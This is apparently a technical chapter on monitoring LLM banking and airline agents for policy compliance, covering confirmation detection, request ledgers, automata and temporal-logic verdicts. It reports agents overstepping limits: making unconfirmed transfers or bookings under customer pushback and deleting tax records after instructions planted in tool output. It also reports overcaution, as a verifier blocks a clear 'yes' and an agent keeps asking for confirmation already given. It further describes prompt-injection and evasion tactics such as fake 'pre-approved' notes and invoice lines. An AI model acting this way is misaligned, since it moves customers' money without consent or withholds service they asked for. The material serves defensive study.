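The result depends heavily on the likelihoods. The 0.50 in the table is the chance that a customer who wants to send money now would save a payee. This customer said she was saving it "for later", which people who want to pay at once seldom say. If we lower that likelihood to 0.05 and change nothing else, the final probability of "send now" falls from 0.90 to 0.49. The calculation also treats each message as depending only on the goal, although the meaning of "carry on with that" depends on what came before it.

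Even if the 0.90 is right, an agent that sent the money would be wrong for one in ten such customers. A better estimate would not make the transfer permissible, because the policy requires the customer to agree to the payment, and a probability is only the bank's estimate of what she wants.

The estimate is still a good reason to check early, because after the fee question a transfer is already more likely than not, and the agent has not yet moved any money. The detector can remind the agent what the policy requires before a transfer. The reminder does little harm if the customer only wanted to know the fee, and if she does want to pay, the agent has the right question ready when she says "carry on".

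### Customers who hide their aim

These likelihoods describe people who are not trying to mislead anyone. Perrault and Allen go further and assume a speaker who wants the hearer to recognise her intention. They contrast their approach with earlier algorithms that infer the goals of someone who does not interact with the observer. Such a person, like a shopper on a security camera, neither helps nor hinders the inference. A goal is harder to infer when someone has a reason to conceal it, because the observed steps may be meant to mislead.

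Most of the bank's customers cooperate because they want the agent to understand them. But they address their messages to the agent and may not know that the detector exists. The detector cannot question them directly, although it can prompt the agent to do so.

An attacker can send messages typical of customers who only want information, then ask for the transfer in the last message. This keeps the estimated probability of "send now" low for most of the session. The detector should therefore use this estimate only to add checks. If a low estimate switched off the check on transfers, the attacker could bypass that check. The automaton avoids this problem because it rejects any unconfirmed transfer, whatever the customer's estimated goal.

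### Keeping a list of open requests

Agent safeguards built on language models generally do without explicit probabilities. A language model reads the conversation, names what the user wants in ordinary language and keeps a list. In *PolicyGuide*, the verifier updates its list before the agent replies to each user message. It receives the policy, the tool descriptions, the workflow graph, the conversation and the latest record of open requests. Kang and colleagues call the update "reconciling", and it has four possible outcomes. A customer who has asked the bank's agent to pay her landlord 900 pounds might next say any of the following:

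- "Make it 950." The request continues, and its recorded position stays where it was until the verifier examines the next step.
- "And send my sister 60." A new request opens at the start of the workflow.
- "I'd like to pay my landlord, please." This repeats the existing request, so the verifier merges the two.
- "Forget the rent." The verifier drops the request.

The verifier then follows each open request through the graph from its recorded position, checking whether the conversation satisfies each step, and stops at the first unmet step. In the original bank session, a request to transfer money would open at message (5), "Fine, carry on with that then". The verifier would move past the identity check, which a tool result has confirmed, and stop at the statement of recipient and amount. The agent would receive this missing step as guidance before replying.

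For each request, the verifier returns the steps already passed with the evidence for them, the current position, the write calls it authorises and guidance for the agent. Ordinary software stores this record, so the next update does not rely on the model's memory of the conversation. It also rejects steps that do not exist in the graph and removes authorisations for unknown tools. These checks catch badly formed records but can miss well-formed ones that misrepresent the customer.

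Some of the four outcomes are riskier to get wrong than others. If the verifier drops a request when the customer has only said "hold on a minute", the agent may have to repeat some questions. If it merges two payments she wanted to make separately, one of them never happens, and she will probably complain. The dangerous mistake is to keep a request open after she has withdrawn it. Suppose she confirmed the rent payment and then said "forget it". If the request is still recorded as "confirmed", a later transfer to the landlord will look permitted.

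Kang and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent received the workflow graph in its instructions and had to track its own progress, with no outside verifier, stored record, guidance or interception of unauthorised calls. On 40 retail tasks, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 35 percent of tasks, compared with 57.5 percent when it had no graph and 72.5 percent with the full system. On 40 telecoms tasks, the figures were 32.5, 25 and 67.5 percent. Tracking progress outside the agent appears to help considerably, but because this version lacked all of those components at once, the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the list of requests. The scores also count only completed tasks, so a wrong entry in the list affects them only if it makes the task fail.

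### A ledger of requests in a car

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes AgentGuardUtil, a system for voice assistants in cars that keeps a simpler list. At every turn, the system adds each explicit request in the driver's message to a ledger. It also reviews each draft the agent produces before the driver hears it or any command takes effect. If the draft reports that something is done, the system checks that the agent has performed the action or is about to. For example, it sends back a draft that reports closing all the windows if there is no matching command.

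At a bank, this would catch an agent that told a customer it had paid both her landlord and her sister when it had paid only her sister. It would not catch the 900-pound transfer, because the agent made the payment it reported. Catching that transfer requires checking what the customer agreed to, which AgentGuardUtil does separately.

People also make requests indirectly. One of Perrault and Allen's examples is "It's cold here", which can serve as a request to close a window. A driver might easily say this, and the ledger will have an entry for it only if the scan treats the remark as a request.

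Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition based on CAR-bench, a set of simulated in-car tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, it attempted 30 hidden tasks three times each. It succeeded at least once in 24 tasks, compared with 20 for the organisers' baseline, and on all three attempts in 16 tasks, compared with 15. That one-task difference is too small to show that the system makes an agent more consistent. The system also used 362,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2.

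The results by task type are more useful here, although each type had only ten tasks. The agent succeeded on all three attempts in seven of the tasks that required it to admit it lacked a capability, but in only four of those where the driver's request was ambiguous. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that software can check whether the agent asked a question and received a "yes", but cannot determine whether it should have asked. They leave that judgement to a second language model, which is sometimes wrong.

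### Several goals, changed minds and vague references

The bank customer's "carry on with that" is ambiguous because it may or may not refer to a transfer. A detector that commits to one reading may interpret everything she says afterwards to fit it. If it assumes she wants the transfer and she next asks "How long will it take?", the question will seem to confirm that assumption, although someone planning a payment for next week might ask it too. It is safer to record both readings and have the agent ask which one she meant.

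The Bayesian table also depends on the customer having exactly one of three goals. She might want to save the account ending 4471 for next month and send 60 pounds to her sister today. Her messages about her sister would then raise the probability of "send now", and a poorly designed detector could attach that goal to the wrong account. Kautz and Allen's preference for the smallest explanation has a similar weakness, because it leads to a single goal whenever one is enough to explain the messages. Listing each request with its own recipient and amount works much better.

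Probabilities adjust poorly when a customer changes her mind, because old evidence continues to count. Suppose she says "Actually, leave it for today" after "send now" has reached 0.90. We might give this message a likelihood of 0.05 if she only wants information, 0.50 if she wants the payee for later and 0.02 if she wants to send the money now. The probability of "send now" falls to 0.28, which is still nearly three times its starting value. The calculation assumes that her goal never changed and treats her last message as further evidence of it. But if she has changed her mind, her earlier messages are out of date. A list of requests handles this by dropping the transfer, provided the labeller recognises the withdrawal.

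It can also be hard to recognise when a customer has withdrawn a request. "Leave it" may refer to the transfer, the saved payee or the whole conversation. As with "carry on", the agent can ask. Too many questions would annoy customers, so the agent should ask mainly when the possible readings lead to different write calls. If a remark could be either of two questions about fees, the agent can answer both.

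### Facts from tools, choices from the customer

Customers also say untrue things, sometimes by mistake. A customer who says "I already passed the security check with your colleague" may sincerely mean yesterday's call. If the labeller records this as "identity verified", the automaton advances as if the check had happened in this session. Kang and colleagues' rule prevents this by allowing only tool results to establish facts.

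The customer's identity, her transfer limit and her saved payees are facts that the agent can look up in the bank's records. The recipient, the amount and her agreement are choices that no database can supply. The bank can send money to a saved payee, but that does not show that she wants it to. The agent's own messages establish neither facts nor choices, so "as you've confirmed" should not count as a confirmation.

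AgentGuardUtil applies a similar rule to facts. One of its policies requires an agent that turns on the air conditioning to close any window more than 20 percent open. If a tool reports the four windows as 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent open, the system works out that the agent must close the first two. The result would be the same even if the driver said that all the windows were shut. The system also blocks any command containing an identifier, such as a destination code, that did not appear in any earlier tool result.

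The rule becomes harder to apply when only the customer can observe a fact, as may happen in telecoms support when the agent needs to know whether her phone has a signal. The τ²-bench simulation used by Kang and colleagues gives the simulated customer tools for operating the phone, but a real company may have only her word. Its policy then has to state which of her reports the agent may rely on, because a false claim to have restarted the phone may waste a diagnostic step, while a false claim to have passed the identity check could lose someone else money.

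When the agent opens an invoice, the text is a tool result, even though a stranger may have written it. The rule correctly ignores a line about the customer's approval, because approval is a choice and has to come from her. But it would accept a line stating that the supplier is a verified beneficiary, because that line presents a fact and arrives through a tool. The labeller should therefore accept facts about accounts and identities only from tools that read the bank's own records.

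## Deciding whether the user has confirmed

Only the customer can supply her agreement, and the labeller has to find it in ordinary conversation. A confirmation is explicit agreement to one stated action, and it counts only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent stated the action and its details first.
2. The customer's reply refers to that statement and accepts it.
3. The details have not changed since.
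4. The customer gave the reply herself. Text in a document or a tool result does not count, and neither does anything the agent writes.
5. No earlier action has used the same confirmation.

European payment law sets similar conditions in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which governs the codes that banks use to authenticate online payments. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. The bank may accept each code only once. Each code is therefore tied to one payment, whereas the labeller has to work out what a "yes" in a chat refers to.

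The regulation also allows one code to cover a batch of payments, if the code is specific to the total and the payees. Similarly, one "yes" can cover 900 pounds for the landlord and 60 for the sister if the agent listed both payments before asking.

### Replies that sound like agreement

"Fine, carry on with that then" fails the first condition because the agent had quoted only a fee. "Just do it" is harder to judge. Suppose the agent proposes to send 900 pounds to the account ending 4471, and the customer replies, "just do it and stop asking". The agent has stated the details, and she clearly wants something done, but she is referring to her own earlier request and may not have checked that the agent's version matches it. In one of Sikaroudi's airline tests, a customer who had asked to downgrade a family's flights gave this reply to the agent's summary, and the agent then made a new booking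 that the customer had never asked for. A company could accept "just do it" for trivial changes, but a policy that requires an explicit yes rules it out.

"Yes, but not that one" refers to the agent's proposal but rejects part of it. The agent has to find out which payee the user means, restate the payment and ask again. It also has to ask again if she says yes to 900 pounds and then says "make it 950". Although she chose the new amount herself, the agent can misread a change as easily as the original request, and the new amount may carry a different fee.

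### Comparing the call with what she agreed to

The detector has to compare the transfer call with the details the customer accepted, but an exact comparison is too strict. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents should ask before acting, checked agents' calls against a reference call for each scenario. Exact matching rejected 477 of 1,133 calls to the right tool. An automated classification attributed 357 of these rejections only to differences in how the same value was written, such as "£900" and "900.00". It attributed another 59 to changed values and 17 to changed targets, which the bank does need to catch. Human reviewers found mistakes in the classification but agreed that differences in representation caused many of the false rejections.

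*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete call when it asks for approval and then runs the saved copy. The details cannot change after approval, so the system doesn't need to compare the approved call with the one it runs. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that converts each proposed action into a standard form before checking its authorisation. The gate also marks the authorisation as used before the action runs, so the same "yes" cannot be used twice.

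The details need a legitimate source too. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents a method that traces each argument of a call back to the user's request, the record of earlier authorised actions, or a safe default. If an account number first appears in a stranger's invoice as part of an instruction to pay, the customer's own request has to support it, even if the number appears again in later tool results.

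### Matching keywords

The simplest recogniser searches the customer's messages for certain words. Sikaroudi's accepts "yes", "yep" or "yeah" in the latest message. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a more permissive one. POLAR is a safeguard that blocks tool calls it finds no acceptable way to undo, but one setting allows such a call if the user has consented. To check for consent, it searches the user's last three messages for any of 16 default entries, including "ok", "please", "go ahead" and "do it". A negative word such as "not" or "stop" cancels a match only if it comes before the agreeing word.

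The table applies both lists to the bank. In every row except the first, the agent has just proposed the 900-pound transfer.

| Customer's reply | Valid confirmation? | "Yes", "yep" or "yeah" in the latest message | Any of 16 entries in the last three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine, carry on with that then" (after a fee quote) | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Just do it and stop asking" | No | Refuses | Accepts |
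| "Yes, but not that one" | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Yes", then "make it 950" | No | Refuses | Accepts |
| "Go ahead" | Depends on the policy | Refuses | Accepts |

Both lists get the first row right by luck, because neither contains "fine" or "carry on". If the customer had ended her question about the fee with "please", it would have counted as consent to the transfer under the longer list. "Don't worry, go ahead" would not count as consent under that list, because it contains "don't". The Korean version has no negative words, so "I do not agree" could count as consent because it contains the word for "agree". Kang, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the detector's effects on safety or usefulness.

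### When customers push back

Sikaroudi tested how agents handle an impatient customer, using the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer service conversations. The airline's policy, like the bank's, requires an explicit yes before any change. Sikaroudi instructed the language model playing each customer to push back, without using the word "yes", the first time the agent asks for confirmation of a change, and to say yes if the agent asks again. An agent that follows the policy can still complete every task by asking twice.

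The experiment compared τ-bench's standard agent with a gated one, which receives the write tools only after a customer message passes Sikaroudi's keyword test. With gpt-4.1, each agent attempted every task once. With Claude Haiku 5.5, they made three rounds of attempts, but a usage quota interrupted the runs, leaving 128 task-runs that both agents had completed.

| Model | Agent | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes | Task-runs passed |
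|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 26 | 20 |
| gpt-4.1 | Gated | 0 of 50 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 50 | 112 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gated | 0 of 128 | 0 | 105 |

The gated agent's counts of unconfirmed changes were bound to be zero because the gate and the measurement use the same test for whether the user said yes. Sikaroudi points this out and bases the argument instead on the standard agent's violations and on how little task success changed.

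The violations appear to be real. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases, the customer had pushed back or had said something that didn't confirm the change, such as giving a user ID. In the other two, both from one task, the customer had said "go ahead". Counting "go ahead" as confirmation would reduce the gpt-4.1 count from 13 tasks to 12. Also counting "do it", as POLAR's list does, would reclassify many of the remaining violations as confirmed changes, without any difference in the agents' behaviour.

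When the customers cooperated, neither Haiku agent broke the rule on any of the 50 tasks, under a slightly looser test that also accepted "proceed" and "go ahead". A company that tested its agent only with cooperative customers would have concluded that the instruction in the prompt was enough. Checking only the final bookings would have missed 8 of the 13 tasks with unconfirmed changes in the first Haiku run under pressure, because τ-bench gave those 8 full marks. But every customer in the pressured runs was designed to push back, so the results do not show how often agents break the rule with real customers.

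The gated Haiku agent passed 7 fewer task-runs than the standard one. In 11 of the 13 task-runs that only the standard agent passed, the gated agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then switched to gpt-4.1 and added an instruction that pushback is no reason to transfer a customer. This time the gated agent passed slightly more tasks than the standard one, but the improvement may be due to the change of model rather than the instruction. Neither difference in task success was statistically significant.

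### A language model that reads the dialogue

Unlike a word list, a second language model can judge what a reply refers to. Kang and colleagues use one as the verifier in PolicyGuard because keyword lists, like those in the airline rules for PCAS, fail when customers paraphrase. Before each write call, the verifier receives the proposed call, the full policy, the conversation and a checklist for that tool. It marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences on what is missing.

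A language model writes the checklists in advance from the policy. The one for booking a flight includes finding out the customer's user ID, searching for flights, offering insurance, and listing all the booking details before getting an explicit yes. This last item counts as met only if the customer confirmed after seeing the full summary. The checklist is advisory, so the verifier may pass a call with an unmet item if the policy does not require it in that case.

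Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the same airline domain, using one model as both agent and verifier. The agent should refuse the request in 24 of the 50 tasks and make a change in the other 26. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent succeeded on all four attempts. ToolGuard, the comparison system, checks calls with generated code that has no access to the dialogue.

| Agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
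|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

Most of PolicyGuard's gain came from refusals. With the verifier, all three agents handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly on every attempt. Without it, GPT 5.4 and Gemini had each handled 18, and Sonnet 23. On the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 stayed at 5 and Gemini at 6, while Sonnet rose from 13 to 15. In the retail and telecoms tests, which used only GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard raised the number of tasks handled correctly by one out of 114 in each.

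These scores are only indirect evidence that the verifier recognises consent, because many of the refusal tasks depend on whether the customer is eligible for what she wants, and τ-bench's customers usually agree readily. The experiment that hid the dialogue tests consent more directly, and no run that required a change succeeded in it. On the refusal tasks, however, the verifier was correct in 99 percent of runs without the dialogue and 96 percent with it. A test containing only requests that should be blocked cannot show whether a verifier blocks too much.

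Both versions in the dialogue experiment used the policy text without a checklist. With GPT 5.4, adding the checklist raised consistent success from 48 to 58 percent of tasks. Keeping the checklist but removing the policy text reduced success on required changes from 44 to 29 percent of runs, because the verifier could no longer identify checklist items that did not apply. When the agent reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it reached 50 percent, so the benefit of a separate verifier seems to come from more than the extra round of reasoning.

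The verifier can also be more literal than a word list. In one task, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier blocked the change because her reply was not the single word "yes". The agent succeeded in one of four attempts at this task with the verifier and in all four without it. In another task, the verifier required a fuller offer of insurance after the customer had declined it. Kang and colleagues traced this error to the checklist, which had turned a description of the insurance into a required script.

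The verifiers that wrongly passed calls did so because they trusted the agent. In one case, a verifier passed a call because the agent said a gift card would cover the fare difference, but the airline's system rejected the payment. A verifier that accepts the agent's arithmetic might also accept its statement that the customer has agreed.

Kang and colleagues also planted false approvals in the refusal tasks, using GPT 5.4. With the verifier, the share of tasks handled correctly on all four attempts fell from 100 to 88 percent when customers claimed that a supervisor had already authorised the request, and to 92 percent when the tool results contained a note saying "pre-approved". Without the verifier, the shares were 75 and 67 percent, respectively. The verifier's instructions do not distinguish a field in the company's records from free text in the same tool result, so it may not resist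 better-written notes as well.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends using a guard model only to decide whether the user has authorised an action, and showing it only the user's raw message. Such a guard is harder to manipulate because most of the attacker's text never reaches it, but it could not tell what a bare "yes" refers to. In the paper's experiment, the guard instead saw the whole conversation except the agent's reasoning and instructions.

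The experiment covered 144 scenarios in staff administration and computer operations, including 24 in which the user had given explicit authorisation. With the guard and two other checks in place, agents built on seven different models carried out 75 to 92 percent of the authorised actions. Instructions alone produced much less predictable results. GPT-4o carried out 79 percent of the authorised actions, but only 4 percent when its prompt told it to be careful, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. A company can adjust the guard's strictness, but a stricter guard will reject more genuine confirmations.

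### Buttons and codes

Sikaroudi recommends a structured control, such as a button, for real deployments. At the bank, a screen could show "Send £900 to the account ending 4471" above the button, and the detector would record a confirmation only when the customer presses it. The labeller would not have to interpret the customer's messages, and typing "just do it" would have no effect. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some systems let users approve, edit or reject an action, which gives the customer a clear way to say "yes, but not that one". A code sent to her banking app would work even if someone else had taken over the chat.

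The confirmation has to come from the user. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Some of these tools require an argument such as `confirm=true` before they delete anything, but the model can supply that argument itself. In one test, the user asked an agent to delete an old note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records as well. Even when the planted text did not mention the argument, the models set it and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts.

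Approval controls are often missing. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools in the protocol's official registry have no confirmation step. Of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default. A bank that builds its agent from these components has to add an approval step itself.

Requiring a button press can also block actions the user has confirmed. If a customer types a clear yes to a rent payment but closes the chat without pressing the button, the rent isn't paid. Similarly, a tool that must ask the user itself may block an action she has already approved in the application, because it has no access to that approval.

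Pressing a confirmation button also doesn't prove that the user read the screen. Yao and colleagues calculated that if applications asked for approval before every tool call not labelled as safe, the share of destructive tool-application combinations with no approval would fall from 61 to 5 percent. But the share of harmless combinations that interrupt the user would rise from 33 to 83 percent, and people who see that many prompts will probably stop reading them.

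Even a careful user can judge a request only by what the prompt shows. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), hidden instructions in a vendor's note influence an agent partway through a task. The agent later asks the user to approve sending a report to an auditor, but the request doesn't show why the action is forbidden. The paper proposes that the prompt describe the combined effect of the steps so far, using a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A bank's prompt, for example, might show that the account number came from an uploaded invoice.

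The European regulation limits the number of prompts by letting banks skip the code for online payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the payments since the last code total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. A bank could similarly let a language model judge a spoken or typed yes for small payments and require the button for larger ones, including the one for 900 pounds.

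## Comparing the conversation with the automaton

After the labeller turns a new message into events, the detector compares each event with the policy, mostly by table lookup. It finds the request the event concerns and looks up the event under that request's current state. It then moves the request to its next state or reports a violation.

### The check at each turn

The pseudocode below compares a conversation with the automaton for the bank's transfer procedure. Each turn is a message, a proposed tool call or a tool result, and δ looks up the next state in the bank's five-state table.

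```
start ← General
for each new turn:
    for each event e in label(turn, session so far):
        if e is a passed identity check:
            start ← Verified
            move every request in General to Verified
        else:
            r ← the open request that e concerns,
                or a new request in state start
            if δ(state[r], e) exists and e meets its guard:
                state[r] ← δ(state[r], e)
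                if state[r] is final: report "satisfied"
                else: report "not yet decided"
            else:
                missing ← the steps on the shortest permitted
                          route from state[r] to e
                report "violated", r, missing
```

The labeller passes on only events relevant to transfers, so it leaves out general questions and the request to save a payee. It treats a customer's first request for a transfer like a change of recipient or amount, since in both cases the agent has to state the new details. Each request stores the recipient and amount the customer confirmed, and the guard compares the transfer call with these details.

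In the original bank session, only three turns matter:

| Turn | State of the request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer passes the identity check | No request yet, but new ones will start in Verified | None |
| "Fine, carry on with that then" | Verified | Not yet decided |
| The agent issues the transfer call | Verified | Violated: the agent has not stated the recipient and amount, and the customer has not confirmed |

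In the second version of the session, the request reaches Done and the verdict is "satisfied".

The required order gives some protection against labelling mistakes. Suppose the labeller wrongly records "carry on with that then" as a confirmation. A confirmation in Verified leaves the request in Verified, because the agent has not proposed anything, so the transfer is still a violation. The automaton would permit the transfer only if the labeller also mistook the fee quote for a statement of the recipient and amount. The order does not protect against assigning an event to the wrong request. If the agent has proposed payments to both the landlord and the sister, and the labeller assigns the customer's "yes" to the wrong one, the automaton will permit a payment she did not confirm.

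To list the missing steps, the checker searches the table for the shortest route to a state that permits the event. If the agent tries to make a transfer before any identity check, the list has three steps. If the customer has confirmed 900 pounds and the agent tries to send 9,000, the guard fails, and the missing steps are to state the new amount and ask the customer to confirm it. A violation doesn't change the request's state, so repeating the same call produces the same verdict.

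Existing monitoring tools such as MonPoly and DejaVu can check guards that link an action to an earlier approval, such as "an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that object" (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). The same paper found that rules that use more of the context depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. This gives the bank another reason to accept facts about accounts only from its own records.

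### Verdicts before the session ends

While a session is still open, it is often too early to determine whether the agent will comply with a rule, so the detector gives one of three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation of the session could comply, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet decided" otherwise. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses these verdicts in TRAC, a monitor for rules about the order of events, and takes their definition from work on runtime verification published in 2006.

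TRAC stores a formula instead of an automaton's state. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the session still has to satisfy. This technique is called progression. A simple version of the bank's rule is "no transfer until the customer confirms", or ¬transfer U confirm, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Progression splits an "until" formula into a part about the present and a part about the future:

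A U B becomes: B now, or (A now, and A U B from the next step on)

When the agent makes the transfer in the original session, there is no confirmation at that step, so "B now" is false. There is a transfer, so "A now" is false too:

¬transfer U confirm → false or (false and (¬transfer U confirm)) → false

The formula has become false, so the verdict is "violated". At the identity check, "A now" was true and the formula did not change, so the verdict was "not yet decided". A confirmation would have made the formula true and the verdict "satisfied".

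This short rule has two flaws. The first is that one confirmation satisfies it permanently, so it would permit any number of later transfers. Alamdari and colleagues have a variant of TRAC that restarts a rule after every verdict, so it can detect repeated violations. But if this rule restarted when the customer confirmed, the confirmed transfer would violate the restarted rule. The bank has to restart it after the transfer instead, as the automaton does when a request reaches Done.

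The other flaw affects customers who never make a transfer. In standard temporal logic, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually, so a customer who asks about fees and leaves would break the rule. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) checks an agent's plan against temporal rules before the agent carries it out, and it has two templates for ordering actions. The first permits an action only after another has occurred, and a plan that contains neither action complies. The second forbids an action until another occurs, and also requires that other action to occur. *CaMeLoT* uses the first for a security rule like the bank's, under which an agent must request human approval before it isolates a computer from the network. The bank needs the first template too, and the backward-looking rule given earlier, "always (transfer → previously ...)", already has this form.

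That rule cannot be judged "satisfied" while the session is open, because the agent might still make an unconfirmed transfer. The automaton's "satisfied" verdict at Done applies to only one request. A duty to do something later, such as the telecoms company's reboot instruction, cannot be judged "violated" while the session is open. Once the agent lifts a suspension, progression adds "eventually tell the customer to reboot" to the session's remaining requirements. When the session closes, the detector must decide both kinds of rule. The agent has complied with the first if it has made no unconfirmed transfer, and has broken the second if the reboot instruction is still outstanding.

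Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to an automaton partly because it keeps the rules separate. TRAC can therefore identify which rule an agent broke, and a company can add a rule without rebuilding the monitor. A bank that runs a small automaton for each rule gets the same benefits. Progression's more distinctive advantage is that the remaining formula shows what the agent still has to do, and software can put that formula into words for the agent's next prompt.

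Progression can also miss a violation that is already certain. Suppose one rule requires the agent to give the reboot instruction eventually and another forbids the agent from ever giving it. No session can comply with both, but progression rewrites the rules one step at a time and leaves both unchanged until the agent gives the instruction, so the verdict stays "not yet decided". Such cases are rare in practice, according to earlier work that Alamdari and colleagues cite, and this one would be a fault in the policy anyway.

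Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct if the labeller is perfect. If TRAC returns "violated", no continuation of the conversation could comply, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation could break the rule. A perfect labeller records every relevant event and never records one that did not happen, which is difficult for software that interprets customers' messages. The proof also does not establish that the formula captures the intended rule. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that a logical guarantee covers the formula and not the sentence a person originally wrote. If the bank's formula omits changes of amount, for example, TRAC can report that an agent complied even though it broke the rule the bank intended.

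### Scoring finished sessions

An auditor reviewing past sessions may want to know how far each one departed from the procedure. Process mining has two standard methods for measuring this. In the bank example, the procedure requires verify, propose, confirm and transfer, but the trace contains only verify and transfer.

Token replay represents the procedure as a chain of places with a step between each place and the next. The first place starts with one token. Each step consumes a token from the place before it and adds one to the place after it. If a step in the trace has no token to consume, the replay supplies the missing token and continues. At the end, it consumes the token in the last place and counts any tokens left elsewhere.

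| | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Session ends | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The missing token is the one that the confirmation should have produced. The remaining token is still waiting for the agent to state the recipient and amount. The fitness score, which is 1 for a trace that fits perfectly, combines the two problems:

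fitness = ½ (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining / produced) = ½ (1 − 1/3) + ½ (1 − 1/3) = 0.67

The other method is alignment, introduced earlier as a way to recognise goals. Here, inserting or deleting a step costs 1.

| Trace | Verify | – | – | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Verify | Propose | Confirm | Transfer |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total cost is 2. In the worst case, no steps would match, so the alignment would delete both recorded steps and insert all four required ones, at a cost of 6. The fitness is therefore 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

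The two scores agree here by coincidence. If the agent had stated the recipient and amount and skipped only the confirmation, token replay would give 0.75 and alignment 0.86. Alignment is usually more helpful to an auditor because it lists the missing steps, whereas token replay shows only where tokens were missing or left over.

Both methods unfairly penalize unfinished sessions if they require every session to reach the end of the procedure. Suppose a customer passes the identity check, changes her mind and leaves. Nobody did anything wrong, but the alignment inserts the other three steps and the fitness is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40, which is lower than the score for a session in which the agent moved 900 pounds without permission.

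Letting a session end in any state fixes this by giving a perfect score to the session that the customer left, but it also changes the diagnosis of the original session. Deleting the transfer leaves only the identity check, which is now an acceptable session, so the alignment needs one edit instead of two. The auditor would then report that the agent made a transfer it should not have made, rather than that it skipped two steps, as in the earlier alignment.

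Either diagnosis could be right. If the customer only wanted to know the fee, the transfer was the mistake, and if she wanted to send the money, the agent should have asked first. The trace doesn't record what she wanted, so the diagnosis depends on the costs assigned to insertions and deletions. If the bank wants its reports to list skipped steps, it can set the cost of deleting a transfer above 3, because a transfer needs at most three insertions, even when all the earlier steps are missing.

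Auditors can use fitness scores to rank sessions for review, compare months and find the steps where most departures occur. But an average can hide serious cases. One unconfirmed transfer in 1,000 otherwise perfect sessions gives an average fitness of 0.9997, so auditors should also count violations.

A detector checking a live session has to determine whether a particular call breaks the policy, and a score of 0.67 isn't enough to determine that. A threshold wouldn't help much, because the score depends on the length of the procedure. Skipping only the confirmation in a ten-step procedure gives an alignment score of 0.95, although the confirmation matters as much as it does in a four-step procedure. The table lookup returns the same result in both cases.

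### Why not let a language model do the whole check?

A language model could read the entire conversation and the policy and list the violations itself, so the bank would not have to build an automaton. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC, in which a language model only labels the events and ordinary software applies the rules.

The researchers collected records of language-model agents working in three simulated environments. In the first, the agent delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as "package 3 should be delivered before package 2". The second was a text-based cooking game with rules such as examining every item immediately after picking it up. In the third, the agent carried out a science task with a thermometer. The agents were told to follow the rules but sometimes broke them.

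Some auditors were language models acting as judges, which read the record and the rules in ordinary language. Some of these judges also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and some of those also received a correct list of what was true at each step. The other auditors combined TRAC with a language model as labeller. Alamdari and colleagues scored each method over 40 runs with F1, a measure that falls when an auditor misses violations or raises false alarms.

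TRAC had the highest scores throughout. Small models used as labellers matched or outperformed much larger models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out whether the sequence of events followed the rules.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels. For the cooking and science tasks, the researchers translated the rules into temporal logic by hand. If a translation differed from the wording the judges read, TRAC would have scored well by applying the translated rule, while a judge that followed the wording would have lost marks.

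Labelling accuracy also varied more than the paper suggests when it calls the models "highly effective" labellers. Every model scored 98 or 99 percent in the science environment, and so did all but the smallest in the cooking game, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 87 percent. With the trucks, every model scored between 77 and 79 percent, so using a larger one made almost no difference. The separate monitor at the bank would also depend on labels, and a larger model might not make them more accurate.

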